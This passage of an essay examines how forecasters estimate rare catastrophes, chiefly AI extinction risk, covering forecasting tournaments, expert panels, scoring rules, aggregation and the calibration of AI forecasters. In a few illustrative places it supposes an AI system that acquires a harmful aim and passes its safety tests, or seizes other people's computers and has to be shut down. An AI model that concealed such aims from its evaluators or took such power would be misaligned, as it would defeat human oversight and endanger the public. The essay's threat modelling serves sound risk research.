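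The ratio measures how informative the panel thinks an indicator is. A panel whose members all shared the same wrong theory would give it a high ratio. Scoring the proxy questions later wouldn't expose this error either. If the panel gives AI systems a 50% chance of passing the test, its overall probability of catastrophe is

0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%

By 2030, forecasters will know whether the systems passed, and many such results could show whether the panel's 50% forecasts are well calibrated. Nothing will have tested the 12% or the 4%. A good score on proxies is therefore evidence of skill at predicting AI progress, but only indirect evidence of skill at predicting catastrophe.

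### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for the event. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If each forecaster expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

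That expectation is essential. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, the other two must do it too if they want to match the answer, and a large enough prize makes that worthwhile.

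Forecasters who think the other team is biased can still have a reason to copy the bias, and friends on opposite teams could collude. A forecaster with unusual information may leave it out if the other team is unlikely to have it. Larger teams reduce this last problem. If each of 50 people on a team independently has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

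To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. They randomly assigned people to three groups, which could win prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were better than the lottery group's. When they scored the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy but still better than the lottery group.

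This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match experts' forecasts as to match actual outcomes. It is weaker evidence about questions that never resolve, because the superforecasters in the experiment were themselves competing for accuracy prizes. On a question about extinction, neither team's forecasts could be scored against the outcome.

A second study shows how two teams can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, yet their policy rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast, assuming no new policies, was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Almost 379,000 people died in 2020, and nearly 317,000 died in the first nine months of 2021. The rankings may still have been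 sound, and later research supported some of them, but the teams' agreement could not show that. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

Neither study asked about events with probabilities of 1% or less. At that level, paying people by squared distance would also have the same weakness as the Brier score, since a forecaster who said 1% when the other team's median was 0.1% would again lose only 0.000081. Comparing the logarithms of the two probabilities would give the tenfold gap more weight. Forecasters could be scored the same day, without waiting for a rare event, but the score would still measure only how well one team could predict the other.

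## How forecasters have done on AI progress and catastrophic risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring on some very distant questions, including the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. The tournament also asked about events only a few years away. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, so forecasters now have a short record on AI progress but still none on AI catastrophe.

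### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments. The Institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was for the two groups to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and converge on good predictions.

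Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the median forecasts. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means that AI causes more than 10% of humans to die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| AI risk | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
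| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

A single sign with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would raise the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 to the experts' median, but the same shift for extinction by 2030 would take a ratio of 200. Estimates also varied widely within each group. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1 in 5 million.

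The two groups disagreed less about how to allocate money. When the Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Four months of argument

The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Others replied that an AI system could use many different weapons and might need to succeed only once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

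They find this puzzling if participants were carefully updating on each other's evidence, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed and worried less about being proved wrong on distant questions. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. Their extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because anyone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in a few decades would forecast the same way. Their overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to explain by sincere belief alone.

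About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI extinction is common in that movement, so the experts may have been more worried than AI researchers in general. Some participants also recall that the two groups began talking to each other only after months of work, when enthusiasm had faded.

Fatigue is probably not the main explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute found much the same thing in a smaller follow-up with 22 people who held opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and mostly understood each other's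 arguments by the end. Participants' own expectations implied that, of the questions resolving by 2030, even the one that would narrow the gap most would close only about one percentage point of it.

The two sides agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of AI disasters happening within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

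Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's forecasts, did not settle who was right either. Participants who scored better tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median forecast for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the experts' figure comes from only five people. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known or argued with for years.

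### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results before they happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
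| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But they weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. If the Olympiad result had guaranteed the other three, the chances would have been 2.3% and 8.6%, and the ratio less than 4. The true ratio is probably somewhere between these, which is still a good reason to trust the experts more on AI progress.

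Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on green technology but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Anyone who concluded from the AI results that forecasters generally underestimate new technology, and adjusted the hydrogen forecasts accordingly, would have made them less accurate.

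Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting that such events won't happen can earn a good score, as calling every plant accident impossible can, but that score is not evidence that catastrophes can't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

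### What short-run accuracy says about long-run risk

The Institute found no basis for adopting the most accurate forecasters' views on extinction. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With this many participants, a strong correlation would probably have shown up, but a moderate one could have stayed hidden because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and that error pulls the correlation towards zero. Predicting benchmark scores may also require different knowledge from judging whether humans could control a more capable machine.

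A more tempting argument uses the AI results alone: the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so their 0.38% for extinction must be too low. But if only advanced AI could cause an AI extinction, that estimate is the product of two judgments:

P(AI extinction) = P(advanced AI) × P(extinction | advanced AI)

Benchmark results bear mainly on the first. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, which it defined as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or would change the world comparably. Hadshar reports the medians among those who answered:

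| AI extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original forecast | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

If fast progress made the superforecasters certain of AGI by 2070 but changed nothing else, their estimate would rise to 1%, still only half of what the experts had said without assuming AGI. When both groups assume AGI by 2070, the ratio between their estimates falls only from about nine to six, so most of their disagreement was about what advanced AI would do.

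The correction could be larger than this. If AGI arrived in 2030, it would have 70 years to cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters did give a higher probability, 3%, for extinction by 2200. They may also have relied on the assumption that the world changes slowly for both judgments. The failure of that assumption for mathematics is a reason to be less sure of it elsewhere.

Fast progress can also lower an estimate. A forecaster who expected disaster soon after AI reached gold-medal level in mathematics should lower their estimate of P(extinction | advanced AI) as years pass without a disaster. A forecaster who expected danger only from much more capable systems learns little from those years. The benchmark errors therefore don't show that 0.38% is too low, and superforecasters' good records on politics and economics don't show that it is right.

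The next tournament questions resolve in 2030 and will not settle this. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01% and experts put it at 0.35%, so if none happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be only 1.003. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, though only on AI progress, and a "no" would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1.

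### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who worry about AI have done better on some short-run questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These are some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

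| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

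The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, but they were easier to make than the tournament's. The forecasters looked one year ahead instead of three, and some of them already knew the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory, expecting about half the actual revenue and several times the actual level of public concern.

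Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. This rating is more closely related to catastrophe than a mathematics score is, but it reflects a developer's judgment of what a model could do, not any harm. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

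### The expert panel since 2025

In 2025 the Institute began a more regular record of forecasts with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

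Two early results came sooner than the panel expected. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about one time in 20, so luck could explain part of the jump, though probably not all of it.

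The other result concerns the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The research organisation METR measures length by how long the tasks take skilled humans. The record was 1.5 hours when a new survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already more than 80% of the rise that experts expected by December. The Institute chose both examples for its public summaries, and the panel's other questions may have turned out differently.

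Unlike the tournament's participants, the panel's members have shifted their views. The Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means the technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Nine months of visible progress may have persuaded the superforecasters when argument had not. But they were not necessarily more afraid, since 70% of the superforecasters in the 2026 survey expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

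### A disputed question

One of the panel's most quoted findings needed a correction. The Institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. Readers noticed that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030.

The two questions can have quite different answers. Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and 15% would choose it otherwise. If the expert gives rapid progress a 12% chance, the expected share is

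0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15% ≈ 23%

So the 23% could reflect a belief that rapid progress is only about half that likely. Some respondents probably answered the simpler question by mistake, and at least one superforecaster said he had. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended asking about the panel's future opinion, saying it can score those answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true.

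The same difficulty affects the panel's forecast of AGI. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave the same probability. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. An expert who was certain that AGI would arrive, but only 80% sure that most of the panel would recognise it, would also answer 80%.

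### When AI systems make the forecasts

AI systems now compete with superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes the Institute's July 2026 finding that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the Institute's own set of questions. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a public contest produced a similar result. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

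AI systems can forecast far more questions than a panel of people, which would make their calibration easier to measure wherever outcomes arrive quickly. It is still unknown whether their skill extends to other kinds of question. Conditional questions, for example, ask how likely one event is if another happens. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions, and it is preparing a new test. Forecasting the chance of extinction given advanced AI means answering a conditional question, and no tournament has been able to score people's answers to it either.

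## Methods for improving low-probability forecasts

After four months of argument, the experts in the 2022 tournament still put the chance of AI extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Better methods might narrow such gaps, or at least show where they come from. But most of these methods have a track record only on ordinary questions, which resolve within months and rarely involve probabilities below a few percent. They may not work as well for probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

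### Asking for percentages or odds

The format of a question can change the answer enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates about extinction by 2100, asking for percentages. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answers were:

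| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which change lowered the estimates. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader blamed anchoring, the pull of whatever numbers come to mind first. On this explanation, percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds make them think of lotteries. Another reader suspected the examples of tiny probabilities. Showing some people those examples as percentages and others everyday examples as odds would help separate the two explanations.

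Readers also debated whether the tournament's own forecasts had the same problem. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the problem probably affected those forecasts less, because most of the experts already had views on the topics and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The first reader agreed but pointed out that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be huge.

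The full effect is implausible for superforecasters, because they gave tiny numbers even when answering in percentages. Their median for AI extinction by 2030, for example, was 0.0001%. A tenfold effect is harder to rule out, and would exceed the gap between their median and the experts'.

### Comparisons and consistency checks

Describing the Institute's research plans in 2023, Avital Morris explained that small probabilities are hard to study because people usually treat them as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about one. The Institute was testing new ways to ask for such estimates. Morris suggested one possible method, borrowed from the psychology of perception, in which forecasters would say whether an event is more or less likely than a known risk such as a lightning strike. A forecaster might place a disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, then narrow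 the range with further comparisons.

A known risk can also anchor a forecast. Forecasters who start from the chance of a lightning strike and work up may stop at a lower number than those who start from a coin toss and work down. Assigning half the forecasters to each starting point would show how much it affects their estimates.

Another approach is to give forecasters a fixed probability and ask them for a quantity. For example, they could estimate the number of deaths from AI accidents that next year's total has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared such questions with ordinary probability questions, using simulations and data from 1,147 people, but did not study rare events.

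The Institute also planned to check whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and a 1 in 1,000 chance over 75 years. The yearly figure implies about 1 in 134 over 75 years, so at least one answer is wrong. Such checks catch careless estimates, but a forecaster whose estimates were all a hundred times too high could pass them.

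Morris mentions that finding out how finely people can judge probabilities has practical value, because some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as the larger. One reader replied that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, raising every tiny forecast would often make it less accurate.

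### Breaking an event into steps

Forecasters can avoid judging a tiny probability directly by multiplying several larger ones, as nuclear analysts do with an event tree. Suppose a forecaster considers how an AI system might cause a long national blackout and gives these invented probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A system acquires a harmful aim | 20% |
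| It passes its safety tests | 25% |
| It gains access to the power grid | 10% |
| It causes a long blackout before anyone stops it | 4% |
| All four | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |

The main attraction of this method is that most of these numbers are in a range where forecasters have some track record. But the errors also multiply, so if each of the four estimates is 1.5 times the true value, their product is about five times too high.

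The product is also the probability of only one path. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that criminals steal the system and cause the same blackout, but the forecaster never thought of it. The true total is then about 0.12%, six times the estimate. Leaving out a path always makes the total too low, and refining the four steps would not reveal the omission.

### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find paths to catastrophe that forecasts miss. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. People tend to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can occur, so moving events from the unimagined group to the imagined one takes deliberate effort.

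Carpenter and colleagues take their model from American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers receive a description of an attack that has never happened and estimate what it would cost them. One scenario described a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and gave the date, time and wind direction. For AI, the procedure would work like this:

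1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate community of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for the kinds of catastrophe that have already happened.
4. It publishes the story and the estimates, then writes another story.

The total expected loss is the sum, over all types of catastrophe, of the yearly frequency times the average loss. Analysts who do not speculate may still think of some scenarios by chance. If they think of a given one with probability π, their estimate falls short on average by

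(1 − π) × yearly frequency × average loss

Suppose a scenario has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion, for an expected loss of $20 million a year. If analysts have a 25% chance of thinking of it, their estimates will leave out an average of $15 million of that annual loss.

This calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but in their basic model those errors cancel out. If the underwriters put the frequency ten times too high, their estimate would be $200 million, and speculation would have made the total less accurate. The extinction survey shows that errors in judging small probabilities can be far more than tenfold and all in one direction, though insurance professionals may do better than the public.

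Keeping the writers and underwriters apart helps limit the effect of fear on the estimate. A frightened writer may imagine an extreme disaster, and if the same person also chose its probability, fear would affect the estimate twice. Carpenter and colleagues recommend this separation and discuss what happens when anxious participants inflate the numbers. They hope the process will reduce both overreaction and complacency.

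A detailed story helps underwriters estimate losses, but it makes frequency harder to judge. The chance of a bomb exploding at one exact corner and time is practically zero, so the underwriters must decide how different an attack could be and still count. If they interpret each story broadly, they could count the same danger ten times in ten stories about neighbouring cities. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that categories must not overlap when analysts add them up, but they don't specify which details matter for judging frequency. They also warn that people who have speculated at length may become overconfident and underestimate what they haven't imagined. Their case for the procedure is theoretical, so its value for events with a probability below 1% depends on how good the underwriters' guesses are.

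### Combining forecasts

When forecasts of a rare event differ by orders of magnitude, the rule for combining them can matter more than any one forecast. Suppose five people give probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The last column shows what happens if the least worried person says 1 in a trillion instead:

| Rule | Combined forecast | After the change |
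| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the probabilities | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Take the median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average the log odds | about 1 in 2,500 | about 1 in 39,000 |

Averaging the log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. This makes sense if the forecasters saw the same evidence and their errors are as likely to double the odds as to halve them, but one extreme forecast can change the result dramatically, and a forecast of zero would make it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament, left out zeros when it used this method, which avoids a result of zero but discards the views of the least worried forecasters. It estimated the risk of extinction from AI at about 1 in 18,000 per year, while the lowest 5% of the remaining forecasts were below about 1 in 80 million.

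Averaging the probabilities is correct if one of the five people is right and nobody has any idea which. But almost all of the 2.2% comes from the person who said 1 in 10, so a single careless high answer can determine the result. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers at either end, but it ignores how extreme they are. If the five had each found separate evidence of danger, all three rules could be badly wrong, just as the safety committee was when it averaged two independent warnings.

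The median worked well on the tournament's first 38 questions, but that doesn't help much in choosing a rule for rare events. If five forecasts are evenly spaced from 40% to 60%, all three rules give 50%.

### Training and small updates

People learn to forecast from feedback, which rare events hardly ever provide. Karger and colleagues proposed that forecasters practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. The training would include distinguishing stable systems, which correct their own disturbances, from unstable ones, in which a small disturbance can grow quickly. The Institute's 2023 plans included similar simulations to test top forecasters' accuracy.

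The designers of a simulated world can run it a million times. If 200 runs end in disaster, the probability of disaster in that world is about 1 in 5,000, and the designers can score forecasters immediately. This is one of the few ways to measure accuracy at such low probabilities. However, forecasters might learn only how the designers think, and if the designers overlooked a danger, forecasters would learn to overlook it too.

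Karger and colleagues also expect the most useful forecasters to be people who keep revising short-range estimates rather than visionaries with a theory of the distant future. They base this on earlier tournaments, which mostly asked about much likelier events, but the arithmetic of small revisions also applies to rare events. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises a probability of 0.5% only to 0.6%, and a forecaster who rounds to whole percentages will record no change. Ten independent signs of that strength would raise it to 3%. Forecasters who update often can notice such a build-up, provided they do not count the same news twice, as the crowd may have done with Myanmar's election.

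Forecasters should also make small downward updates as the forecast period runs out. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening within a year and the risk is spread evenly, the chance that it happens in the remaining time should fall to about 0.5% after six months without one, even if there is no other news.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters can look for events that would change their forecast instead of trying to improve the final number. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters. In about an hour, each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot, usually one for each of three dates. The result was a *conditional tree*, a diagram showing how the estimate would change along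 a path of events.

The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be with and without it. This makes it possible to calculate how much each forecaster expects to learn. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The *value of information* is the average fall in uncertainty from learning whether the event happened:

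value = H(now) − [P(event) × H(if it happens) + P(no event) × H(if it doesn't)]

Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic consider whether, by 2030, developers will have to shut down an AI system that has seized control of other people's computers:

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the incident | 20% | 10% |
| Extinction by 2100 if it happens | 26% | 5.5% |
| Extinction by 2100 if it doesn't | 6% | 0.5% |
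| Extinction by 2100 now | 10% | 1% |
| Share of uncertainty removed on average | 8.9% | 11.4% |

The worried forecaster's uncertainty is 0.325 now and would average 0.296 afterwards, a reduction of 0.029, or 8.9%. The forecasts are also consistent, since 20% of 26% plus 80% of 6% is 10%, the forecaster's present estimate. A sceptic who said 1% now, but 5.5% and 1% for the two outcomes, would be contradicting themselves.

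An event can be informative to both people without bringing them closer to agreement. The gap between them would grow from 9 percentage points to 20.5 if this incident happened, and shrink to 5.5 if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues measure this separately with the *value of discrimination*, the fall in disagreement that the pair should expect. Here it is about a fifth of their disagreement.

### Which indicators mattered most

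McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. These five scored highest with the superforecasters:

| Event | By | Share of uncertainty removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or services | 2030 | 3.55% |
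| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI at high cost | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

AI systems could meet the conditions of the second question by, for example, freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For questions resolving later, the advantage was similar in size but not statistically significant.

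The superforecasters tended to favour events in which AI had already done concrete harm. Experts also found such events informative, but put more weight on what AI systems could do and whether researchers had aligned them with human intentions. The leading question has a drawback as a warning, because many people will be dead by the time it resolves. The questions about power-seeking and lost rights might leave more time to act.

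Many of the experts' ideas combined several conditions, such as an AI accident followed by a weak political response. McCaslin and colleagues note that requiring several weak signals to occur together can produce a stronger one. But the combination is also less likely to occur, which makes it a less useful indicator. The interviewers noticed that people were still drawn to dramatic but improbable events.

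The scores reflect what eight people expected to learn from the events, which may differ from what they would actually learn. They made many of the judgments in under a minute each, and the experts who supplied most of the ideas were unusually worried, with 13 of the 21 putting the chance of extinction above 10%. Answering even the top-scoring question would remove only about a sixteenth of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The study includes estimates below 1% and identifies which observations would change them, but it can't establish whether they are right.

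### Adversarial collaboration

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a test together. Morris describes two rules that the Institute had begun to use. Each side must show that it understands an argument before rebutting it, perhaps by stating the argument so well that its supporters can't tell an opponent wrote it. The two sides must also agree in advance which near-term results would change their estimates of long-term risk.

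The second rule addresses a weakness of the 2022 tournament. Experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts on many short-run questions but disagreed sharply about extinction. If both sides expect the same result and would react to it in the same way, the result will not show who is right. Committing in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But in the Institute's smaller follow-up, even the best near-term question would have closed little of the gap, so the method may reveal the structure of a disagreement long before resolving it.

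### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast as well as skilled humans on some sets of ordinary questions, but the evidence on unlikely events is less encouraging. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five leading models of the time on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

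Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated model, gave 36 events probabilities below 10%, averaging 5.4%, but seven of them (19%) happened. If the forecasts had been accurate and the events independent, seven or more would have happened less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the model underestimated the probability of unlikely events, which is the more dangerous error when forecasting catastrophes. But newer models may do better, and 36 forecasts are far too few to test calibration at 1%, let alone at 1 in 1,000.

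OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the worst calibration, which Nel attributes to its extended reasoning. A more likely cause is that the model misinterpreted the instructions, which asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability of "yes". Its answers were right 65% of the time, although only 40% of the questions resolved as "yes", so it must often have answered "no". Yet it gave a probability below 50% only once in 300 questions, so when it answered "no", it probably reported its confidence in that answer. The format of the question may have influenced the forecasts more than the forecaster's beliefs did, as with the public's extinction estimates.

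Techniques that improve AI forecasts on ordinary questions can also cause problems when probabilities are very low or very high. In a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, 38% of the prize-winning bots limited how low or high their forecasts could go, and these bots tended to score higher than the other winners. Such limits keep a bot from losing many points on one confident mistake, but they hide the differences between very small risks, as do the minimum forecasts that tournament organisers can set.

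*Platt scaling*, another common technique, corrects forecasts by stretching or shrinking their log odds. Metaculus found that it modestly improved bots' Brier scores. If past results supported multiplying the log odds by 1.3, a forecast of 40% would fall only to 37%, but a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would fall to about 1 in 7,900. A correction supported by thousands of ordinary questions could make a forecast of catastrophe almost eight times too low, and detecting the error would take thousands of questions about rare events.

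## Deciding when faint evidence justifies action

Two people can agree that a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and still disagree about whether to act, because the decision also depends on how much the disaster would destroy, what a precaution would cost and how well it would work. It can therefore make sense to take precautions against a disaster while believing that it almost certainly won't happen.

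### The alarm threshold

An *alarm threshold* is the probability at which a set response begins. To derive it, let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of a precaution and r the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent. The expected totals are

without the precaution: p × L

with the precaution: C + p × (1 − r) × L

The precaution is worth taking when it lowers the total, which means

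p × r × L > C

p > C/(r × L)

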